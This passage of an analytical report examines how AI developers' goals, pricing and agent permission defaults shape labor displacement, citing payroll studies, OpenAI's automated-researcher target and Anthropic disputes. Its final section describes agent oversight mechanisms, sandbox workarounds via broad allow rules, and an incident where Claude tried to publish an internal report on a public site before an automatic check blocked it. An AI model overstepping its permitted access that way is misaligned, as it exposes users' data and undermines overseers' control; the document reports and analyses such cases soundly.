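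Autor and Thompson (2026) take a position between these views in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They agree that nobody can predict exactly which occupations will thrive, but think we can learn a lot from how AI changes the expertise a job requires. If AI removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment may grow while pay falls. If it removes the routine tasks, there may be fewer jobs but better pay for the experts who remain. So Gans goes too far if the claim is that we can learn nothing from design. We can learn which workers are likely to face more competition, but the number of jobs also depends on customers and employers.

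Employers decide what to do with the time that AI saves. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan (2026) urge companies to use the gains from AI agents to develop new products and services, as well as to cut costs. One company could expand after buying an agent while another bought the same agent and laid people off.

### What US payrolls show

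The most relevant evidence on jobs so far comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

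Overall employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people but did not lay off more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

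The researchers used Anthropic's data on how people use its AI, Claude, to separate automating uses from complementary ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation of automating use, which is a typical difference between occupations. With more recent usage data, the estimate was about 8%. For complementary use, the estimate was too close to zero to show an effect on this age group, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by 2.4% more per standard deviation.

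This evidence fits the view that AI reduces employment when it replaces people at tasks, but not when it assists them. However, it concerns how people use AI, not how developers design it. All the usage data come from Claude, so both sides of the comparison include products from the same developer. Some kinds of work may also be easier to hand over to AI, however the product is designed.

We also can't be sure that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the education of the people now entering them. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9 points. The 9-point figure could be too low, because AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people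 learn at university. Exposed occupations also grew rapidly during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But by then they were back near their pre-pandemic position, so a return to normal can't explain the later decline.

In the American Community Survey, a national survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Some of the jobs that disappeared from the ADP sample may have moved to firms outside it.

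In the previous version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline after controlling for changes at each firm. Estimates with that control have since become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data, so they now emphasize the simpler comparison without it, which shows the gap growing from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they write that they don't regard any single study as definitive.

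In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

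Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and manages a shop instead isn't working in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. Together, the studies suggest that AI may be closing some routes into skilled work but has not yet put large numbers of graduates out of work.

### Is employment the right measure of influence?

People can keep their jobs and still lose influence. Brynjolfsson ties bargaining power to whether a worker has something the employer can't do without, especially knowledge that exists only in people's heads. American air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both keep people safe, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. A school could train parents to replace striking crossing guards within days, while a new controller needs years of training. The textile mills that displaced skilled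 weavers employed many people, often children, but the work took so little skill that these workers had hardly any power to demand better conditions. The smart hard hat could similarly weaken aircraft technicians' bargaining power, even if airlines hired more of them.

Labor's share of income is a better measure of the influence people have through spending. Labor's share of the value produced in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, and Acemoglu and colleagues link such declines to automation. But labor's share doesn't measure whether employees have a say in what their employer does, or whether officials could refuse an order.

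Workers' age also matters. In the payroll study, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, which is hard to write down and so hard to automate. People acquire that knowledge by starting in junior jobs. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, fewer people will have this kind of bargaining power when today's experts retire, even if total employment looks healthy until then.

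## What do AI developers say they are trying to build?

Some AI companies explicitly aim to automate paid work. OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which Acemoglu and colleagues quote, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is "highly autonomous" and outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Software that made every accountant ten times faster would not be AGI in this sense if the accountants still had to direct it.

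Other definitions of AGI don't require autonomy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, separates capability from autonomy, much as Feng and colleagues do. It rates capability by how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. On its scales, an AI could outperform nearly everyone and still work as an assistant. But the paper proposes a way to measure progress and doesn't commit Google to selling any particular kind of product.

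### OpenAI's roadmap

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target for the automated researcher is March 2028.

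An intern does what a researcher asks, but the second step, an automated researcher, could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). People at OpenAI currently do that work when they set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders began to describe their aims in terms much closer to augmentation. In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the goal was to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expected that a key long-term role for people would be deciding what is worth doing. The first of the three company goals in the same post is to build an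 automated AI researcher.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI could automate research and leave other decisions to people, and Altman and Pachocki argue that making AI safe will require AI systems that do research. They also describe the 2028 goal more mildly than Altman did in his livestream, saying AI would do "a significant fraction" of the research alongside staff. Still, OpenAI changed its wording a good deal in a year while keeping the same target date.

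### Full automation and its alternatives

Mechanize is more direct. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who wrote *The future of AI is already written*, started the company in April 2025 to "enable the full automation of the economy", beginning with white-collar work. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu expected wages to rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI could not perform. This defense conflicts with the company's goal, since automating every job would leave no such roles. Besiroglu, like Barnett, said that if wages did fall, people could live on other income.

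Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he compared it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could work on their own for days or weeks, as a capable employee would. This describes replacing people, at least as employees. Anthropic has gone a long way toward this in its own software work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the company said its AI, Claude, already wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026.

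Meta and Microsoft have presented their goals as alternatives to other approaches to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any person. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own aims, and contrasted this with automating all valuable work. Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes Suleyman as saying it would work in service of "people and humanity".

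"Personal" and "humanist" describe whom the AI should serve, but not how much work it should take over. Allianz's automatic pet insurance payouts serve customers well, but they replace claims handlers. It is also hard to infer Meta's conduct from its slogan. Unger and Narayanan point to its plan to record employees' keystrokes as training data. They think the purpose is to replace those employees, though such records can also train assistants.

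### How a goal reaches a product

A company's goal can affect its products through the tests it uses to judge its models. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on the kind of finished work that professionals produce in 44 occupations, and experts compare the results with a human's work without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives agents whole freelance projects and scores them on whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Neither test gives a model credit for asking its user a good question halfway through. A developer that uses these scores to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that finishes more work alone, even if the other works better with people.

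OpenAI uses a similar measure on its own research agents. It sorts tasks by how long a person would need, then estimates how often the agent succeeded and how often someone had to step in. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but someone still stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures from November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

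A developer could count human interventions to help it either assist people or replace them. It could study the interventions to find where people contribute most, then make those contributions easier. It could also treat every intervention as a defect to remove, and a company with a deadline for an automated researcher has an obvious reason to do so.

Training data also reflects this goal. Most professions lack records of the steps people take in their work, and Unger and Narayanan name Mercor as a company that exists to collect them. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where other developers can train and test their agents. Each simulation needs a way to judge whether the agent has done well. If that judgment depends only on the finished work, training rewards the agent for finishing work but not for explaining itself clearly to a colleague.

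A company's goals probably also affect whom it hires, though this is harder to measure. Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch AI, a research institute, for Mechanize, which Barnett also joined. The head of the campaign group PauseAI US responded by calling Besiroglu a traitor. Few people who feel that way will apply to Mechanize, so its staff are less likely to include anyone who would argue for a different product.

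### Do stated goals change what companies build?

Patents offer some evidence that AI inventors lean toward replacement. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) classified 24,758 AI patents from about a decade by whether the invention emphasized automating tasks or involving people, and found that automation dominated. Patents that built on existing technology mostly concerned predictable tasks that one person does alone. More disruptive patents extended to mental and unpredictable work, but still favored tasks done alone over collaborative ones. In healthcare, many patents covered automatic analysis of images such as heart scans, and fewer helped doctors plan treatment for a particular patient.

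But we can't tell from a patent for software that reads scans whether hospitals will employ fewer radiologists. The patents also come from many organizations and predate the alternative goals that Meta and Microsoft announced in 2025, so we can't use them to learn whether a company that changes its goal then invents different things.

Constantinides and Quercia suggest several reasons for the pattern, including the short-term savings from cutting labor costs and the failure of useful research to reach inventors. AI patents have cited only 13.4% of publications from the main venues for human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision. A company that sincerely wanted to build collaborative AI might therefore have less to build on. Still, Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses are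 moving toward collaborative AI after automation disappointed them.

OpenAI's own research department offers better evidence of a goal's effect, because it both set the target and uses the agents. By mid-August 2026, its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly notes that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. But attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents have replaced people at this task, though the researchers who ask for help still direct the work.

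We would expect roughly this if OpenAI's stated goal were shaping the product, but also if OpenAI had never announced a goal, because coding agents are useful to anyone who writes software. We can't separate the two explanations by comparing OpenAI with a company that has the same technology and a different goal, because no such company is available.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This shows that a developer can act on a stated commitment even when doing so disrupts its work. But if it gave up a particular automation project, it would presumably use the chips for another project, which might automate something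 else.

### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI leaders began to argue in public about whether people should ever hand major decisions to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball thought insiders shared this view because it seemed inevitable to them, not because they liked it. Ball published the argument in November as a personal view in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such insider, an employee of a large AI lab who did not prefer a future in which AI ruled people but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. If many developers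 think like this, they could be building toward an outcome they would regret.

On November 25, 2026, the news site Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic favored giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and on Amodei's past remarks. In February, for instance, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he imagined research groups led by AI systems that gave orders to humans. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

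Anthropic's rivals had already taken the other side, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* event that month.

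In a post on the day of the Axios report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that letting AI govern society would be "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei's view of such automation was "mixed". He thought it could save many lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also thought AI might need limits on how independently it could build the next AI systems.

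Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Some of Amodei's remarks fit his distinction fairly well, since letting AI take over a safety-critical task such as driving isn't the same as letting it govern.

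The distinction is less helpful when disempowerment is gradual. Governing consists largely of tasks, such as assessing a tax return, deciding a benefit claim or drafting a regulation. A government could hand these over one at a time, with good reasons in each case, without ever deciding to be governed by AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of gradual handover. Amodei's willingness to slow deployments is more relevant here because it would apply to the automation of ordinary work as well as to formal transfers of power.

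Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). OpenAI has not changed its target for an automated researcher, which gives the charge some support. But Anthropic is also automating software development, and Amodei said that all AI companies were building products that automate increasingly complex work.

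Five days later, OpenAI made its position more specific in *People must remain in control of the future*, which begins with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

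Even a strict version of this proposal would limit how capable AI models are, but not how much they do without a person. A model far below any limit on superintelligence can still complete a whole task on its own, as Allianz's automatic pet insurance payouts show.

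## Why might replacing labor earn developers more than assisting it?

Employers spend far more on wages than on software. If a developer sells a tool that helps an accountant, the employer will probably compare its price with that of other software. If the developer sells a system that does the accounts, the employer can compare its price with an accountant's salary. Investors describe this as selling into the labor budget, the money an organization spends on wages and contractors. The size of that budget gives developers a financial reason to build replacements even if they would rather build assistants, though it doesn't guarantee that they will get much of the money.

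### How much larger wages are

An analyst quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, puts US GDP at about $32.5 trillion a year. Workers receive roughly $16 trillion to $19.5 trillion of this, based on the two measures of labor's share discussed earlier (about half and about 60%). Mechanize's 2025 estimate of $18 trillion for American workers, which Dyos reports, is therefore reasonable. Mechanize estimates wages worldwide at around $60 trillion.

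Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to the analyst Ben Bajarin, cited in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The world's wage bill is about 40 times as large, though it includes China.

The gap between spending on labor and spending on software is smaller within a single company. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz puts labor at about 12% of revenue for companies in the S&P 500 and software at 1–3%. Large companies also pay suppliers, who have wage bills of their own. In customer support, labor makes up 60–70% of costs and software 15–20%, according to figures Tunguz collected, so wages are only three to five times software spending.

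### What a buyer might pay

Suppose an employee earns $80,000 a year. An AI assistant that saves 10% of their time is worth up to $8,000 a year to the employer, though it might sell for much less. Microsoft charged $30 a month per user, or $360 a year, when it launched its Copilot assistant for office software in 2023. An agent that does the whole job is worth up to $80,000 a year, or somewhat more if we include benefits.

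Replacement looks ten times as valuable here only because the agent does ten times as much work. Ten employees who each save 10% of their time free up one salary's worth of time between them, the same amount as the agent. But the employer can collect the agent's saving more easily. Ten people with four free hours a week are all still on the payroll, and the employer has to find them other useful work or reorganize so that nine can do the job. If an agent replaces one of them, payroll costs fall almost immediately, so the employer will probably pay more for the agent.

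### Why the seller may not get the salary

Errors reduce what the agent is worth. Suppose a colleague on the same salary spends a fifth of their time checking its work, at a cost of $16,000, and the mistakes that get through cost another $14,000. The employer would then pay at most $50,000 for the agent. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool must be nearly flawless to be useful, while a collaboration tool can be useful even if it is far from flawless. They mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. An expert who uses an assistant can ignore its bad suggestions, so its errors matter less.

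Competition could reduce the price much further. Suppose the agent uses $5,000 of computing a year, and several developers sell equally good ones. Each can win customers by undercutting the others until the price is a little above $5,000. The employer, or its customers, would then get most of the $50,000. At a price of $6,000, the seller would keep $1,000. The seller of ten assistants at $360 each, with computing costs of $60 each, would keep $3,000 for saving the same amount of labor. Rivals can undercut assistants too, so developers have reason to prefer whichever product is harder to copy.

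Bank of America's analysts assumed in June 2025 that most of the value would go to buyers, as Fortune (2025) reports. They counted $18.6 trillion in annual wages across seven kinds of office work and projected that agents could handle 10% of that work by 2030. If software sellers captured 8% of the value, they would earn about $155 billion a year. For an $80,000 job, 8% is $6,400, nearly twice the revenue from ten $360 seats. So replacement could pay better even if buyers keep most of the savings. But the 8% is an assumption, and a price war could make the actual share much lower.

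So far, competition hasn't pushed Anthropic's prices down to the cost of computing. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, Part 2* (Parekh, 2026). But according to an estimate in Fortune (2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cutting the price of running AI by 30–50% a year. At that rate, the price would fall to between a third and an eighth of its current level in three years.

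In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, expects the market to split into basic and premium products. Basic tools for the mass market compete on cost and get cheaper. Premium products, which handle difficult tasks or replace highly paid workers, have higher profit margins and are harder for customers to leave. This supports the case for replacement, but more powerful products also use more computing.

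### From seats to results

The way a developer charges affects whether it gains or loses when people leave the process.

| What the customer pays for | Example | When the seller earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | Microsoft's Copilot for office software, $30 a month at its 2023 launch | When more people use the product |
| Computing used | Claude Sonnet 5, $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output in 2026 | When the model does more work, with or without a person |
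| Each result | Intercom's Fin, $0.99 per resolved customer service case | When the AI finishes more cases by itself |

A developer that charges per user can lose money if its product makes workers too productive. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a tool that made 100 workers 50% more productive increased sales by 22% but left work for only 82 people. A developer that charged per user would lose 18% of its revenue, while one that charged per unit of output would gain 22%. Charging per user therefore gives developers a reason to keep people involved in the work, or at least to keep them as users.

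Payment for usage is more neutral. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. At the Claude prices above, which come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a task that requires two million tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $5, whether it saves the customer ten minutes or a whole day. The price depends on the cost of computing, not directly on anyone's salary. Developers do earn more from long tasks, and an agent that works alone for hours will usually use more tokens than a person asking occasional questions. But a programmer who directs several agents all day also uses a lot.

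Of the ways to price AI, charging per result is the closest to selling labor. According to Monetizely's *The Revenue Line*, Fin, an AI customer support agent, was approaching $100 million in annual revenue. At 99 cents per resolved case, that would be about 100 million cases a year. Suppose a support worker costs $50,000 a year and resolves 10,000 cases, or $5 per case. The AI would then cost about a fifth as much, and the employer could compare the two without estimating how much time the AI saves.

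Under this kind of pricing, a case that the AI passes to an employee earns the seller nothing. This gives the seller a reason to make the AI more reliable, but also to let it try again when it should hand the case to an employee, or to make the button for reaching a person hard to find. If the contract counts a case as resolved whenever the customer leaves the chat, the seller also gets paid when customers give up.

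Buyers could write contracts that reward human involvement. An insurer might pay for each correctly settled claim and require an employee to approve every payout, as Allianz does with Project Nemo. The developer would then profit from making the employee's review quick and accurate. So payment per result favors removing people only if the contract doesn't count their involvement as part of the result.

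### What developers tell investors

Companies often give investors a "total addressable market", the revenue they would have if they captured every possible sale. Some AI companies describe theirs in terms of work. In August 2026, Nolan described a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic was preparing to claim a market of more than $30 trillion, based on all the work AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for products that do a person's work from start to finish is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

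Parekh reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and described the company's opportunity as expanding that amount. An AI company could expand the value of knowledge work by making workers more productive, replacing them, or doing work that nobody does now. The figure shows that Anthropic wants investors to compare the company with the labor market, but not how much of its revenue it expects to come from replacing workers.

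SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion in its prospectus. It estimated that AI applications for businesses made up $22.7 trillion of this, or about 80% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*).

These estimates reflect what companies want investors to believe, and investors have good reasons to discount them. Damodaran calls a $22 trillion AI market "fiction". In 2019, Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the value of the miles people traveled by car and public transport worldwide. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told Axios that US regulators were very unlikely to challenge SpaceX's figure. A company's early estimate can also be far too low. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) notes that Amazon's 1997 prospectus mentioned only the $90 billion book market.

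The prices investors pay are more informative because they imply how much revenue AI companies will need. Damodaran calculates that to justify a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion in annual revenue within ten years, even with generous profit margins. That is fifteen times the $80 billion annual rate that Sacra estimates Anthropic had reached at the end of October 2026. For all companies that sell AI products and services, Damodaran estimates annual revenue of $5 trillion, more than three times what businesses outside China now spend on enterprise software. Software budgets will grow over a decade, but investors are probably also counting on money that now pays wages, or on a great deal of new work. Damodaran notes that the scenarios with the largest AI market also involve significant job losses, including in highly paid jobs.

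According to Monetizely, Julien Bek of the venture capital firm Sequoia argued in March 2026 that "autopilots", which sell completed work, are paid from customers' labor budgets from the start. Tunguz instead recommends that sellers first get a contract from the software budget and later expand into the labor budget, and that their sales teams ask customers what ratio of software to labor spending they want in three years. Under this strategy, a product that enters a company as an assistant may be the first step in a plan to replace people.

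Tunguz also describes some agents as alternatives to the next hire, so the buyer doesn't have to dismiss anyone. This fits the US payroll data, in which employers hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations without laying off more of them. These agents may also be easier to sell, because the people who would have been hired aren't there to object.

### What customers pay for now

AI companies have not yet captured much of the labor budget. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. According to Fried, those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on its products in the third quarter of 2026. Tunguz estimates that companies spend 1–3% of revenue on ordinary software, which is at least ten times as much. The low figure leaves room for growth, and Bajarin took it as a sign that "we are so early", but it is equally consistent with AI remaining a modest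 expense.

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from products that people direct. Parekh says Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, which does office tasks, have grown faster than any earlier software product. A person usually gives these products a task and uses the result, so their success shows that developers can earn a lot without removing the user. Yet Brunicki uses Claude's coding as an example of AI that replaces human work from start to finish. Both can be right, because a programmer can use Claude Code to finish a project that would otherwise have required three more people. Revenue figures don't show whether the customer paid to help the programmer or to avoid hiring those people.

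Customers also resist high bills. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes organizations that cut back on Claude Code because of usage costs, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. If AI reliably saved these companies whole salaries, they shouldn't mind bills that are small compared with those salaries. The Fortune article similarly criticizes AI companies for telling investors a story about productivity that the returns don't yet support.

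Some employers have reversed attempts to replace workers with AI. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia canceled 45 job cuts in August 2025, weeks after linking them to a new voice bot, and admitted that it had misjudged whether it still needed the jobs. A union said that calls had been increasing.

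These cases show that the cost of poor service can exceed the wages an employer saves, but two companies are too few to show how common this is. Both used the AI of 2024 and 2025, and better models might remove the reason for the reversals, especially in customer service, where many cases are routine. But Klarna's customers may want to talk to a person even when the software can solve their problem, in which case better models would help less.

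### Can a developer turn the money down?

Ordinary shareholders could object if a company gave up profitable products to keep people employed, but Anthropic has unusual freedom to give them up. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. After the offering, its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could sell their shares but couldn't outvote the founders. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors.

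Anthropic has less freedom with its suppliers. Fried reports $637 billion in computing commitments, many of which last for years and require minimum payments even if the company doesn't use the capacity. Many of its customers pay by usage and have no long-term commitment. If Anthropic withdrew a popular agent because it replaced too many people, it would lose the revenue immediately but still owe most of the money for the computers. It could try to run assistants on them instead, but it would need enough people to use those assistants heavily.

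## Do default settings change how much people delegate to AI agents?

A developer that can't afford to withdraw a profitable agent can still choose how often the agent stops to check with a person. The default setting determines this for everyone who never changes it. Defaults give developers a lot of influence over delegation if most people keep them, but matter much less if people who want more autonomy change the setting. Some of the best evidence comes from coding agents, because Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code and then changed its default in August 2026.

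### How permission settings work

A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer and fetches material from the internet. It is most cautious when it asks the user before each action. Claude Code comes close to this in manual mode, one of six modes described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In this mode, it reads files freely but asks before most edits, commands and network connections.

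Users can pre-approve a list of actions so that the agent asks for permission less often. A narrow rule might let the agent run one project's tests, but a rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits nearly anything, because the agent can write a Python program to do things it isn't allowed to do directly.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so that it doesn't have to ask about every step. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder, and needs approval only to go further, for instance to use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 would each interrupt the user.

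Automatic review gives those remaining approvals to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without review. For most other actions, the second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

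In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Full access lets the agent work with almost no checks. Anthropic recommends it only on isolated systems, where a mistake can't spread. Both companies put the word "dangerously" in the command that turns it on.

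### Defaults in late 2026

Products with similar options have different defaults. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") and *Workspace agents security overview*, and *Permissions & Trust* from Posit, which makes data analysis software.

| Product | What the agent does without review | Who reviews other actions by default | How to get more autonomy |
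|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Reads files and edits the project | A second model | Start it with the checks turned off |
| ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, September 2026 | Edits files and runs routine commands inside the workspace | The user | Enable automatic review or full access in the settings, then select it |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Actions that don't change anything | A person | The agent's author changes the approval settings |
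| Posit Assistant, August 2026 | Operations it classes as safe | A second model | Switch to a mode that approves most actions |

OpenAI's own staff already used automatic review heavily, but the company still advised people to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, automatic review didn't appear in the menu until the user enabled it. So a developer that has automatic review does not have to make it the default.

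However, the two coding agents differ less than they appear to. Codex's sandbox lets it do a lot without asking permission, while Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval of most edits and commands. So Codex users had less reason to abandon a cautious default, and OpenAI had less reason to change it.

In a workplace, the employer may choose the default. Administrators can select settings for apps connected to ChatGPT that range from always asking to never asking, according to an OpenAI help page. Administrators can also set the starting mode in Claude Code or remove auto mode altogether. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

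### Claude Code under a cautious default

Until August 2026, Claude Code started people in manual mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, under this default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who refuses a bad command at the approval prompt doesn't need to interrupt it later. But experienced users may also take on harder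 tasks, which would require more corrections under any setting.

The comparison doesn't show that experience made people delegate more. The analysis of automatic approval covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have wanted the agent to have more autonomy from the beginning. People who disliked working with an agent had probably stopped long before they reached 750 sessions.

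Anthropic also points out that the default could have produced some of the trend. If everyone starts with manual approval, people who prefer automatic approval have to switch to it. Had everyone started with automatic approval, the same mix of preferences might have led experienced users to switch to manual approval instead.

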